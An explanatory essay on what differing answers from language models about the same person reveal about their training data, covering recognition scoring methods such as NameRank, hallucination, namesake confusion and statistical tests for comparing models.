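# What differing answers about the same person reveal about language models' training data

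## How a person on the web becomes an answer from a model

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Its developer takes most of that collection, called the corpus, from the public web, so the model can often give a short biography of someone who has left traces there. Given the same name, one model may describe the person correctly, another may describe a namesake (a different real person with the same name), another may make up a life, and another may answer "unknown". Because few developers publish their corpora, people have begun to use such answers as evidence of what text went into each model. That inference sometimes holds but often fails, because many things besides the corpus shape the answer.

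In June 2026 a website called In the Weights made these differences easy to see. Two former OpenAI employees, Joey Flynn and Thomas Dimson, built it, according to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*. The name refers to a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that hold whatever the model can state without looking things up. The site puts a question close to "Who is this?" to 13 models of very different sizes, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has only about a billion weights. Each model returns up to ten candidates, each with a short description and a confidence level. beSpacific's *Are You In the Weights* quotes the site's explanation that software then groups similar descriptions and computes a strength score, the average strength of recognition plus a bonus for the number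 of models that recognised the person. The highest score is 996, for names like Mozart. The builders warn that typing errors lower the score, that common names do worse, and that models can invent details.

*Who's in the weights?*, a write-up of a small experiment with the site, covers 291 real people, from household names to the obscure. It uses the 13 models' separate confidence scores, each between 0 and 100, rather than the combined score. For one judoka, the scores were spread across that scale, high for some models and very low for several. Averaged over everyone, the most confident model scored about 90 and the least confident about 18. Yet the rank correlation between a typical pair of models was about 0.65, where 1 means they ranked the people in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

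Those results fit together once level and order are kept apart. Suppose one model gives four people 95, 90, 85 and 80, and another gives the same four 40, 20, 10 and 0. The order is identical. With a cut-off at 50, though, the first model "knows" all four and the second knows nobody. One can write each score as

score = level of the model + prominence of the person + remainder

and only the remainder, the part peculiar to this model and this person, could point to a difference in what two developers collected. It is not small. If 0.65 is an ordinary rank correlation, as its description suggests, its square is 0.42, so one model's ranking accounts for well under half of the variation in another's. The wide choice of people probably flatters even that figure, since almost any two models will put a film star above a minor athlete. Some of the remainder is also plain noise.

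A model's stated confidence is also not the same as recall, which means stating a correct fact from the weights alone. The experiment did not check the facts. NameRank, the scoring method in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), is stricter and credits only a specific fact that a model could not have guessed.

### From page to answer

The path begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Developers crawl at different times and from different starting points, and a site's owner can admit one crawler and block another. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of this stage for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive, and ran to the end of 2024, but the copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023. A model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which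 its training text holds little or nothing, can therefore differ between sources in one corpus. Suppose an invented novelist, Tamsin Orrell, got a Wikipedia article in 2024. The Olmo 3 corpus could include her only through the web crawl, while a developer with a newer copy of Wikipedia would also have the article from there.

The next step is selecting which pages to train on. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion web documents, many of them duplicates, and kept 3.15 billion for the training mix. They kept only English text, so someone known mainly through pages in Georgian would be almost absent. They also used the pages that a classifier rated highest up to seven times, and in their example they dropped the lowest-rated 40%. Selection therefore affects a person's exposure count, which is the number of times the model trains on text about that person, including copies and repeats.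 If Orrell has one page in the top band and two in the bottom, her exposure count under such a scheme is seven, all from the top page, compared with three if every page is kept once.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes the selected text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each position it assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next. Training then computes the loss, −log *p*, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise *p*. After enough passages in which "novelist" follows Orrell's name, "novelist" becomes a likely continuation. The model holds this only as a tendency, not as a database entry, and millions of other tendencies compete for the same weights. Small models have less room and tend to lose what they learned about rarely mentioned people. Olmo 3 comes in versions of 7 and 32 billion weights that share most of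 their training text, so a name that only the larger one recalls would be almost no evidence about which text was collected.

Models differ in how they process names even before training begins. Each model family has a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives some first names their own token while splitting others. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) finds that which names get their own token varies by model and is uneven across names associated with different races and genders, even after accounting for the names' frequency and length. The study also compared how models arrange 7,460 first names relative to one another, all of them single tokens in every open-weight tokenizer examined. The similarity index averaged 0.694 for models from the same family and 0.544 for models from different families. It is unclear how much of this carries over to recalling a particular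 person.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant and teaches it when to decline to answer. It uses far less text than pretraining. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, about 130 to 1. Post-training therefore has little room for new biographies, but it can change what the model outputs. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six pretrained models from four developers with their post-trained versions and concludes that post-training changes how a model reads out content it already represents. For three of the six, the developers also released intermediate versions. If one of those versions names Orrell and the next does not, the pretraining corpus cannot explain the difference, because both versions share it.

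A model can also store information that it fails to produce when asked. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions and asked for the matching words. The models persistently failed on 15 to 29% of the English items, yet picked out most of the missing words in a multiple-choice test. After 21 failures, supplying the correct first letter raised success by 50 percentage points over trying again without it. The researchers acknowledge that the letter may only have narrowed the search, and they tested dictionary words, not people. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that a person is absent from the training data just because a model doesn't seem to know them.

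Some changes to the prompt have little effect. When *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* asked its questions in Chinese instead of English, no group's recognition rate (the share of models that stated a specific correct fact) changed by more than 0.04. Access to web search matters a great deal, because when a model looks a person up, its answer reflects the current web rather than its training text. Systems with search also differ in how often they name individuals. *Who Gets Named* (2026) gave the same 120 prompts to four such systems and found that Grok named an individual in 38.0% of responses, Perplexity in 34.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 21.8% and Gemini in 9.3%.

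In the last step, the model produces probabilities for the next token, and software usually draws one at random in proportion to them. If the probabilities after Orrell's name are 0.40 for "novelist", 0.35 for "chemist" and 0.25 for "judge", two draws from the same model agree with probability 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, so they disagree about two times in three. An observer who asked two models once each could easily mistake such a disagreement for a difference in training data.

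The investigator's problem is then easy to state:

answer = f(corpus, model size, training recipe, prompt and tools, chance)

Investigators can see a model's answers and want to use them to learn about its training data, but other factors can produce the same differences between answers. Investigators have to hold those factors fixed, or measure them, before inferring anything about the training data.

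### Contamination and mixed-up namesakes

Researchers use "contamination" in two senses, and both bear on questions about people. In one sense, the training corpus contains the test. If somebody publishes a quiz about minor novelists with its answers and a crawler saves it, a model may answer the quiz correctly without having been trained on any ordinary page about them. Its score then overstates what it would recall about similar novelists. Developers try to remove such material, and Ettinger and colleagues released the tool they use to do so.

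In the other sense, the corpus contains text that another model wrote. This can happen by accident, as machine-written pages spread over the web, or on purpose. For a later stage of training, Ettinger and colleagues added synthetic questions and answers derived from Wikipedia and Reddit, and reasoning text generated by QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If an older model invents a literary prize for Orrell and a newer one trains on that output, both will credit her with the prize. From outside, this looks the same as two developers having collected the same mistaken web page.

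A model can mix up namesakes without contamination of either kind. The corpus may hold one accurate page on Tamsin Orrell the novelist and another on Tamsin Orrell the bridge engineer, and the model may still describe one person, a novelist who builds bridges. Each fact in that answer is accurate, but the model has combined facts about two different people. Having namesakes also seems to lower recognition a little. *Who's in the weights?* compared German footballers of similar fame and found that those who shared a full name with several other notable people scored somewhat lower.

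### Why a confident answer is weak evidence

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. The models gave three different titles and years, all wrong. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, one model gave three different dates in three attempts. Answers that change arbitrarily between attempts are called confabulations, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes them as a sign that the model has no stable belief. The differences between the three dissertation titles therefore don't show what each model's training data contains about the dissertation, and the correct title may be missing from all three datasets.

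Errors in the corpus are one cause of hallucination, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that it would occur even with an error-free corpus. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The test for the sorting task is half valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half errors drawn evenly from E. A model sorts them by calling a statement valid if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|. If it sorts wrongly at the rate *m*, then its rate of writing errors satisfies

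error rate ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true ones in a certain overall sense, and is normally small after pretraining. Birthdays show how the bound bites. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the corpus never gives the date, sorting is close to a coin toss, *m* approaches 1/2, and the error rate approaches 1.

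A related result concerns facts that the training text does contain. In a simplified setting, a model's hallucination rate on a type of fact is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear in the text exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The intuition, an old one from statistics, is that if many things have been seen only once, many more have not been seen at all. Most facts about little-known people appear only once, so models should guess most often about these people, for whom the question of training data is most interesting.

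Post-training could in principle suppress the guesses, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, a model that is right with probability *p* raises its expected score by answering whenever *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). Most benchmarks set *L* at 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. At *L* = 3, the threshold is 0.75. If two models trained on the same corpus are each 60% likely to be right about Orrell's profession, the one tuned with *L* = 0 would answer and the one tuned with *L* = 3 would return "unknown".

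The cleanest measurement of how much models differ in claiming knowledge they lack comes from microbiology. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 species names and asked 57 models how much they knew about each, explicitly allowing them to answer that the species was unknown. Although no corpus holds research on a species that does not exist, the share of invented names that a model claimed some knowledge of ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. The share also depended on the wording of the question. For one small model, it fell from 98% with the briefest wording to 74% with the most detailed.

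Bayes' rule shows how this affects an inference about training data. Suppose there is a 20% chance beforehand that a model's corpus has anything on Orrell, and that the model would claim to know her 95% of the time if it did. The species figures can stand in for how often it would claim to know her if the corpus had nothing. For the worst model that rate is 92%, so the claim multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.92, or 1.03, and raises the probability from 20% to 20.5%. For the best model the rate is 0.5%, so the claim multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.005, or 190, and raises the probability from 20% to 98%. The 95% is an assumption and the species figures are for bacteria, not people, but the same claim can clearly be strong evidence from one model and almost none from another.

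Fluent detail is also weak evidence that an answer is accurate. Bownds (2026), in *What six AI models do and don’t know about me*, checked models' accounts of his own career. DeepSeek invented about a third of its account, including a book he never wrote. ChatGPT's account included fine details that no other model gave, all correct, but he found nothing in the style of the two texts to tell them apart. He checked only a handful of answers about one person. He also used private browser sessions to discourage web search, but these do not turn it off, so some of ChatGPT's details may have come from a search. A model may also guess some facts correctly without having seen a page about the person. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) argues that models can infer ethnicity from a name. Ethnicity may then suggest a likely nationality or birthplace.

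### What an investigator may want to know

People who compare such answers often have different goals. Someone may only want to find out whether a model has learned about a given person. This requires asking repeatedly, with search switched off, for a specific fact the model could not guess, and also asking about invented names to measure how often it makes up an answer.

A writer or rights holder may instead ask whether a developer used one particular page. A model's recall of the person is weak evidence of this. If forty pages give Orrell's birthplace, a model that states it correctly may have learned it from any of them, and a model that doesn't may still have trained on all forty. The test has to use something that only that page contains, such as its exact wording.

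Others want to know what a whole corpus is made of, such as how much of it is news or in Korean. That requires a statistical estimate over many people or many texts, because no single biography can settle it, however accurate. The model's general level of confidence has to be removed first.

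## Asking many models about one name and scoring the answers

A reliable test of whether models know Tamsin Orrell, the invented novelist, repeats one fixed question and scores the answers by a rule chosen beforehand. The largest example is NameRank, a method Bojie Li and Noah Shi describe in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They asked 36 models, 20 from Western developers and 16 from Chinese ones, about 4,685 people and things such as software, research papers and companies.

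### Putting the question

The investigator first turns off web search and memory, which many chat assistants use to keep facts from a user's earlier conversations. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) distinguishes this stored history from what the model learned in training. If Orrell once told an assistant about her novels and now asks it who she is, it may just repeat what she told it. Sending the question through a developer's programming interface, as Li and Shi did, normally avoids both features unless the caller adds them.

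The question should be open and always the same. NameRank's prompt begins "Tell me what you know about", followed by the name and a short description. It also includes instructions to answer "unknown" if the model does not recognise the name, and to keep to about 150 words. A narrower question would miss some knowledge. For example, a model that can name Orrell's best-known book but not her birthplace would seem not to recognise her if asked only where she was born.

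The description has to identify the right person, or the model may answer about a namesake, but it must not include anything that the answer could later be given credit for. Li and Shi allow a role, an employer and a field, but never a specific work. For Orrell, "a novelist in Leeds who writes historical fiction" would do, but naming one of her novels would give away too much. A small outside rerun, *A NameRank Case Study of Jarrett Ye and FSRS* (2026), written by the model GPT-5.6 Sol, suggests how much difference naming a work can make. It used the same scoring to test 37 models on one software developer. With a neutral description, 14 models recognised him. When the description called him the creator of FSRS, an algorithm that schedules flashcard reviews, 28 did. Fourteen models switched to recognising him and none switched the other way. If each switch were equally likely to go in either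 direction, the probability of a split that lopsided would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁴, or about 0.0001.

Li and Shi had tried the same change on 11 people and found almost no average effect (−0.01), with individual changes between −0.11 and +0.11. One possible reason for the difference is that 31 of the 37 models in the rerun recognised FSRS. A model that recognises the algorithm can add a true detail about it, such as that the flashcard program Anki includes it, and the scoring may count this as knowledge of its creator. One developer is too few to be sure, but it is safer to leave works out of the description.

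Finally, the investigator repeats the question. Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each token. At zero, ten repeats give nearly identical answers and add little information beyond the first, so the repeats should use the model's ordinary setting. NameRank takes only one answer per model and name, which is reasonable for averages over thousands of names but not enough to compare two models on one person.

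### Scoring the answers

To check the answers, Li and Shi wrote a reference answer of 100 to 200 words for most names, using sources such as bibliographic databases, award records and encyclopedia entries. A separate judge model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then read the name, the description, the reference answer and the reply, and returned yes or no.

The judge returns yes only if the reply states at least one specific fact that is true of this exact person, that a model could not easily guess, and that does not follow from the description. For example, "Orrell is a British novelist admired for her period detail" does not qualify, but "Orrell wrote *The Salt Ledger*" does if she wrote it, even if the rest of the reply is vague. The judge may use its own knowledge to reject a claim, but may accept one only if it can positively confirm it. For little-known groups such as competition medallists,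 the instructions are stricter and allow credit only for facts in the reference answer or major, widely documented achievements.

The score is then the share of models that pass:

NameRank(*e*) = (1/*M*) × Σ rec(*e*, *m*)

where *M* is the number of models and rec(*e*, *m*) is 1 if model *m* recognised the person or thing *e*, and 0 otherwise. If 9 of the 36 models recognise Orrell, she scores 0.25. The other 27 may have answered "unknown", described the engineer of the same name, or invented a life, and all of these count as zero.

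Leaving aside refusals, the judge accepted 84,518 replies and rejected 43,831, so about a third of the replies with any content contained no creditable fact. Li and Shi also computed how similar each reply was in meaning to the reference answer, on a scale where 1 is identical, but this simpler automatic measure would not have caught the rejected replies. Accepted replies averaged 0.88 and rejected ones 0.80, with heavy overlap, because an invented biography of a computer scientist reads much like a real one.

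Null names are invented people put through the same steps as real ones, to show how often the judge gives credit for a guess. NameRank used 45 invented entries with matching descriptions and invented reference answers. The invented people scored at most 0.02 on average. Invented research papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title reveals the topic and makes good guesses easier.

Those figures are averages over the whole panel, so they are less informative about any single model. Each model was tested on only 41 invented people and artefacts. Even if a model got no false credit, its true rate could be as high as 7%, because a model with that rate would still get no false credit in 41 tests about one time in twenty. Li and Shi found that most false credit went to the smaller open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), so an investigator comparing a small model with a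 large one should test both with more null names.

Good null names are also hard to make. Staufer and Morehouse paired common first names and surnames from different countries, searched Google for each pairing and for versions with changed vowels, and dropped any for which Google suggested a different name. The remaining names are unlikely to belong to real people, but they are unusual combinations that give weaker clues to nationality than most real names do. Models' guesses may therefore be less accurate for these names than for real people absent from their training data.

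### What the variation between models contains

Li and Shi calculated how much of the variation in the yes-or-no verdicts each factor explains. The person or thing asked about explained 56%, and the model explained 9%. The 56% includes 37 percentage points explained by group, such as novelists or medallists, because each entry belongs to one group. Only the remaining 35% or so could reflect differences between corpora, and it also includes chance because each model answered only once per name.

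A second experiment allows a rough separation of chance and wording effects from stable differences in which models know which people. Li and Shi put four wordings of the question to the panel for 136 entries. Any two wordings gave the same verdict for the same model and entry in 90 to 91% of cases, so they disagreed in about 9.5%. If a model passes with probability *p*, two independent draws disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The chance variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is half of that, or about 0.048. About half of all the verdicts were positive, so the total variance was about 0.25, and chance and wording together explain roughly 19% of it. In this smaller sample the entry explained 53% of the variance and the model 11%, leaving 36%. Subtracting the 19% leaves about 17% for the stable differences.

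Even that 17% is an upper limit on the effect of training data. Nearly every model recognises a film star and almost none recognises a complete unknown, so strong and weak models differ mainly on the names in between. Adding one number for the person and one for the model can't reproduce this pattern, so part of it would end up in the leftover share even if every model had trained on the same text.

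### How well the scores hold up

The judge comes from a family that is itself on the panel, which includes three Gemini models. A judge might confirm a false "fact" that its relatives also believe. To test their dependence on one judge, Li and Shi had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 score the same 538 replies. Gemini accepted 57% of them, Claude 58% and GPT-5.1 42%. Gemini and GPT-5.1 agreed on 84% of verdicts. Since two judges with those acceptance rates would agree on about 49% by chance, the usual correction (Cohen's kappa) gives

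(0.84 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.69

where 1 would be perfect agreement. For Gemini and Claude it was 0.89.

All three judges ranked the groups in the same order, from authors listed on a GPT-5 report at the bottom to named machine-learning methods at the top, but the scores themselves are much less reliable. Computer science faculty scored 0.58 under Gemini and 0.28 under GPT-5.1, a far larger gap than for the groups at either end. Li and Shi report these results by group and not by panel model, so they don't show whether a judge favours models from its own family. For an investigator comparing a Gemini model with a Claude model, it would be safer to use a judge from neither family or to check the answers by hand.

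Wording matters less, though more than Li and Shi suggest. They write that it moves levels by a point or two at most, but across the four wordings their own results range from 0.12 to 0.18 for winners of mathematical olympiad gold medals and from 0.76 to 0.81 for writers. The tables are therefore a better guide than the summaries of them. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent running Claude models carried out the planning, coding, experiments and writing under the authors' direction, which may or may not explain such slips.

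Scores also depend on how recent the models are. For most established groups, recognition rises by about 0.2 to 0.3 for each year later a model's knowledge cutoff is, even for people who were well documented long before any of the cutoffs. The newest Anthropic model on the panel, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June 2026 according to Epoch AI, so the panel predates the strongest models of December 2026. A later run would probably give higher scores overall, so scores can be compared only within the same run.

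Li and Shi also used the cutoffs to check whether the people credited on DeepSeek's V3 report score low because they are obscure or because the models trained too early. Their names became easy to find as a group only when the report appeared in December 2024. Models with earlier cutoffs recognised 1% of them and models with later cutoffs 12%, a rise of 0.11. Better-known comparison groups rose by 0.35 over the same split. Li and Shi take the difference of −0.24 as evidence that obscurity explains the low scores. That conclusion is shakier than it looks, because a group that starts near zero has little scope to match the others' absolute rise. A rise from 1% to 12% is also what one would expect if some models had learned a few names from the report or from pages that followed it. Results for the people listed on OpenAI's GPT-5 report fit Li and Shi's reading better, with 5% recognition before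 publication and 4% after.

### Why asking a model how well it knows someone fails

It would be much cheaper to ask each model which people it knows. Li and Shi tested this with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed each model 3,350 pairs drawn from 400 real entries and 30 invented ones, and asked which of the two it knew more about. The model could also answer that it knew both equally or neither. From the choices they fitted a scale on which each entry has a strength *s*, such that, ties aside, the model prefers *i* to *j* with probability

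e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*ᵢ) + e^(*s*ⱼ))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies many sports ratings.

Averaged over the three models, the resulting ranking matched NameRank's fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. But any two models' rankings correlated at 0.90 or more, while each model's ranking had almost no correlation (between −0.09 and +0.04) with how much information it could produce about the entries it recognized. The self-reports track general fame, which is the least useful part of the answer for an investigator looking for differences between models, because the models share it.

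The near-zero figure probably overstates the failure, because the measure of how much a model could say rests on a single reply and depends on which facts the reference answer includes. A simpler comparison uses pairs in which the model had shown knowledge of only one entry. The models chose the entry they knew in 63 to 74% of cases, chose the other in 9 to 14%, and otherwise mostly declined to choose. In 684 tries, they preferred an invented name to one they knew only once. Self-reports therefore work fairly well for filtering out invented people but are a poor measure of what one model has learned. The same worry applies to In the Weights, whose strength score draws on the models' own confidence levels, according to Digital Today. However, rating one's confidence in an answer is a slightly different task from comparing two names.

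### Measuring associations with a name

In February 2026, Staufer and Morehouse measured how strongly eight models associate a name with each of 50 attributes, from native language to net worth, rather than whether a model can say anything specific about a person. They used 100 famous people for each attribute and ran 100 invented names for comparison.

Their method gives the model a sentence with a broken-off ending, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and asks it to correct the last word. Each attribute has up to five phrasings. Each phrasing runs with the first two characters of the true answer and with 20 random pairs of characters, which makes 105 prompts when there are five phrasings and one true answer. The method then ranks each value *v* that the model produced by

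score(*v*) = 0.95 × *c*(*v*)/*c*max + 0.05 × *p*(*v*)

where *c*(*v*) is the number of prompts that produced it, *c*max is the highest such count, and *p*(*v*) is the average probability the model gave it, less what it gave when the sentence was about an unnamed person. If "Leeds" came up 40 times with an average of 0.6, and "London" 20 times with 0.9, Leeds would score 0.98 and London 0.52. Some developers do not reveal probabilities, and for their models Staufer and Morehouse counted each completion as a vote, so they advise caution in comparing models.

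Precision is the share of the values selected by this ranking that were correct. For famous people it varied widely:

| Attribute | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Grok-3 | Command A | Gemini Flash 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Native language | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
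| Place of birth | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Spouse | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Father | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Mother | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Net worth | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The three small models on the right do worst on facts about family and birthplace, which are hard to guess from a name. Cohere's Command A scores 0.81 for fathers but 0.28 for mothers. The gap might come from its training text or from a quirk of completing two-letter fragments, and the audit can't separate the two explanations. Models also often gave consistent but wrong answers. For example, several answered "ambidextrous" for one person after another.

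Staufer and Morehouse also ran user studies. In the first, 60% of 155 European Union residents surveyed wanted to try a tool that shows what a model associates with their name. In the later studies, 303 EU residents tested GPT-4o on themselves, each choosing three attributes. They judged 45% of its top guesses correct. It did well on sex or gender (94%), native language (77%) and eye colour (72%), but got the occupation right for only 2 of 30 people and the height for none of 47. Accuracy was 50% among people who thought their name revealed their background and 28% among the rest, which suggests that GPT-4o inferred much of this information from the name. Accuracy was also higher for details that people had seen or put online (61%) than for others (32%), so GPT-4o may have recalled some of them. Afterwards, 72% of participants wanted models to erase or correct what they generate about them.

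Staufer and Morehouse point out that GPT-4o was often right even about less common traits such as blue eyes, which guessing "brown" every time would not achieve. The prompts may explain part of this, because they include the first two letters of the true answer. The random letter pairs always contain a vowel, so "bl" appears in a prompt only when the true answer starts with it. Prompts about a person with blue eyes therefore contain a hint that prompts about a person with brown eyes do not. Facts that a name barely suggests, such as occupation, are more informative for tracing training data than the attributes with the highest accuracy.

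### Testing a difference between two models

Suppose that an investigator asks two models about Orrell ten times each, with the same prompt and judge. Model A is right in 9 draws and model B in 1. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both models were equally likely to be right. There were 10 right answers among 20 draws. If they fell at random, there would be C(20,10) = 184,756 equally likely ways to place them. In C(10,9) × C(10,1) = 100 of these, A has nine, and in one, A has all ten. Counting the same splits in B's favour gives

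*p* = 2 × 101/184,756 ≈ 0.001

Chance is a poor explanation of that difference. A split of 7 to 3 would give *p* ≈ 0.18, which is little evidence, and with one draw each the test can't detect a difference.

The calculation assumes that the investigator chose the comparison before seeing the answers. A panel of 36 models has 630 pairs, and a cut-off of 0.05 could flag about 30 of them by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 630 gives a safer cut-off of about 0.00008, which a result of 10 against 0 meets but 9 against 1 does not. Choosing the person after seeing the answers causes a similar problem. When Ye, the developer in the rerun, posted his results on a forum, a reader objected that picking a person's best-known project biases the comparison in the project's favour. An investigator who decides to study Orrell because model A gave a striking answer about him should discard that answer and test with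 new draws.

A small *p* indicates that the models differ, but not why. Model B may have trained on the same pages but be smaller or more inclined to decline. Recording each type of failure separately helps, because nine replies of "unknown" call for different follow-up questions than nine biographies of the bridge engineer.

Publishing the test can contaminate later training data. Li and Shi released all their questions, reference answers and model replies, so a future model may train on the reference answers and on the false claims in the replies. The invented people would also no longer be reliable null names, because each now has a published biography. Anyone who plans to repeat a study should invent new null names for each run and keep some of the real names and reference answers private.

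## Telling apart people who share a name

If a model always describes the bridge engineer when asked about Tamsin Orrell, its training data may still contain plenty of text about the novelist of the same name. Training text identifies people by name, not by a unique number. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) point out in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* that a model therefore has no built-in record that two people who share a name are separate. It can only infer from the surrounding words which facts belong to the same person.

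One model can contain information about many people and things that share names. Hu and colleagues built a database from GPT-5.1's answers, starting with one person and then asking about the people and things that each answer mentioned. They gave every entry its own number and a short description, and included the description in later questions about that entry. Of the roughly 1.6 million entries, 131,990 share 41,275 names, or about three to a name. These include films, places and university departments as well as people. The researchers checked 100 pairs of entries with the same name by hand, and the two entries in every pair described different things.

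### One life, a blend or a list

A model given a name that several people share can write about one of them, merge several into one person, or describe them separately. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, sorted biographies into these three groups. They took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, with an average of 4.6 people per name, and gave five models Wikipedia passages to write from. Llama 2 13B merged two men named Dick Hanley, combining the birth year of a swimmer (1936) with the death year of a man known for American football (1970).

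Human readers judged that each of that model's biographies described an average of 1.0 person, although the facts came from an average of 1.7 people. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, mostly listed people who shared a name separately. Readers counted an average of 2.2 people in its biographies, and the facts came from 2.3. These models are old and worked from supplied text, so the figures don't show how often a current model blends people from memory. The AmbER sets in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) also collect shared names and are also meant for systems that look up documents.

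### Why an unmentioned namesake may still be in the corpus

Suppose that a footballer and a chemist share a name. Corpus A holds 900 pages on the footballer and 100 on the chemist, while corpus B holds 200 and 300. As a simplification, let each model choose whom to describe in proportion to the pages. Model A then describes the footballer 90% of the time and model B 40%. If an investigator asks each model once, they name different people with probability

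0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

even though both corpora contain both people. At temperature zero, where a model gives its likeliest answer, they would disagree every time. Repeating the question helps less than one might expect, because ten draws from model A would all describe the footballer with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35.

Which person a model names depends on how much its training corpus holds about one compared with the other. A third corpus might have the same 300 pages on the chemist as corpus B but 4,000 on the footballer, and a model trained on it would name the chemist only about 7% of the time.

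Language models can describe both meanings of a shared name and still answer about the wrong one. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) chose 49 names that could mean either a company or something else, such as a person, an animal or a place, and confirmed that six models could describe both meanings. They then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a date of birth. The models picked the right meaning 85% of the time when it was the one they favoured and 75% when it was the other. The models tended to favour the meaning with more Wikipedia page views, which the researchers used as a stand-in for frequency in the training text.

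A more controlled experiment comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They trained models from scratch on artificial statements, some of which were between 2 and 100 times as common as others. The common and rare statements shared many of their tokens but each had a distinguishing part. Even when a prompt included the rare statement's distinguishing part, the models sometimes gave the common statement's answer. The researchers divided the rate of these errors by the rate of correct answers to the common prompts, and found that the result followed

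*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀)

where *P* is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and *P*₀ are fitted constants. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much to *R* as going from 10:1 to 50:1. If real names behave similarly, asking model A about "the chemist" will sometimes still bring back the footballer.

The style of the pages about a person also matters, not just their number. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 2 7B on two conflicting biographies of each of 1,000 invented people. The two versions appeared equally often but in different styles. When one was written like a newspaper article and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper version's facts a higher probability in 64% of tests. The figure was 61% when the other version was written like a social media post. A model might therefore favor a chemist who appears mainly in news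 reports over a footballer of the same name who appears in as many fan posts.

Models don't always choose the best-known person with a given name. Chiang and Lee gave models passages about several people who shared a name. When the models wrote about just one of them, they chose the person with the most page views in only 45 to 55% of cases, which is close to chance because the passages covered about two people on average. The supplied text may have overridden any preference the models had from training.

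### Bringing out the other bearers

Asking about the bare name several times shows whom a model describes by default. The investigator can then ask about each person with that name by adding a short description, as *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* does. The description helps but doesn't always work. When Sedova and colleagues added the type of thing they meant, accuracy on the less favoured meanings rose from 75% to 85%, but one model, asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", still replied that Boeing was a company. Zhang and colleagues found more errors when the distinguishing part was short compared with the shared part, so "an organic chemist who taught in Lyon" should work better than "the chemist".

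The description should also rule out any better-known person with the same name. In October 2026, Wang and Song gave three models short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 public figures (*When the Text Is Silent*, 2026). The models had to label each person's occupation, age and country from the text alone. When the text described, for example, a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, no model substituted the public figure's details. When it mentioned only a detail such as a hobby, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's occupation in 17% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did.

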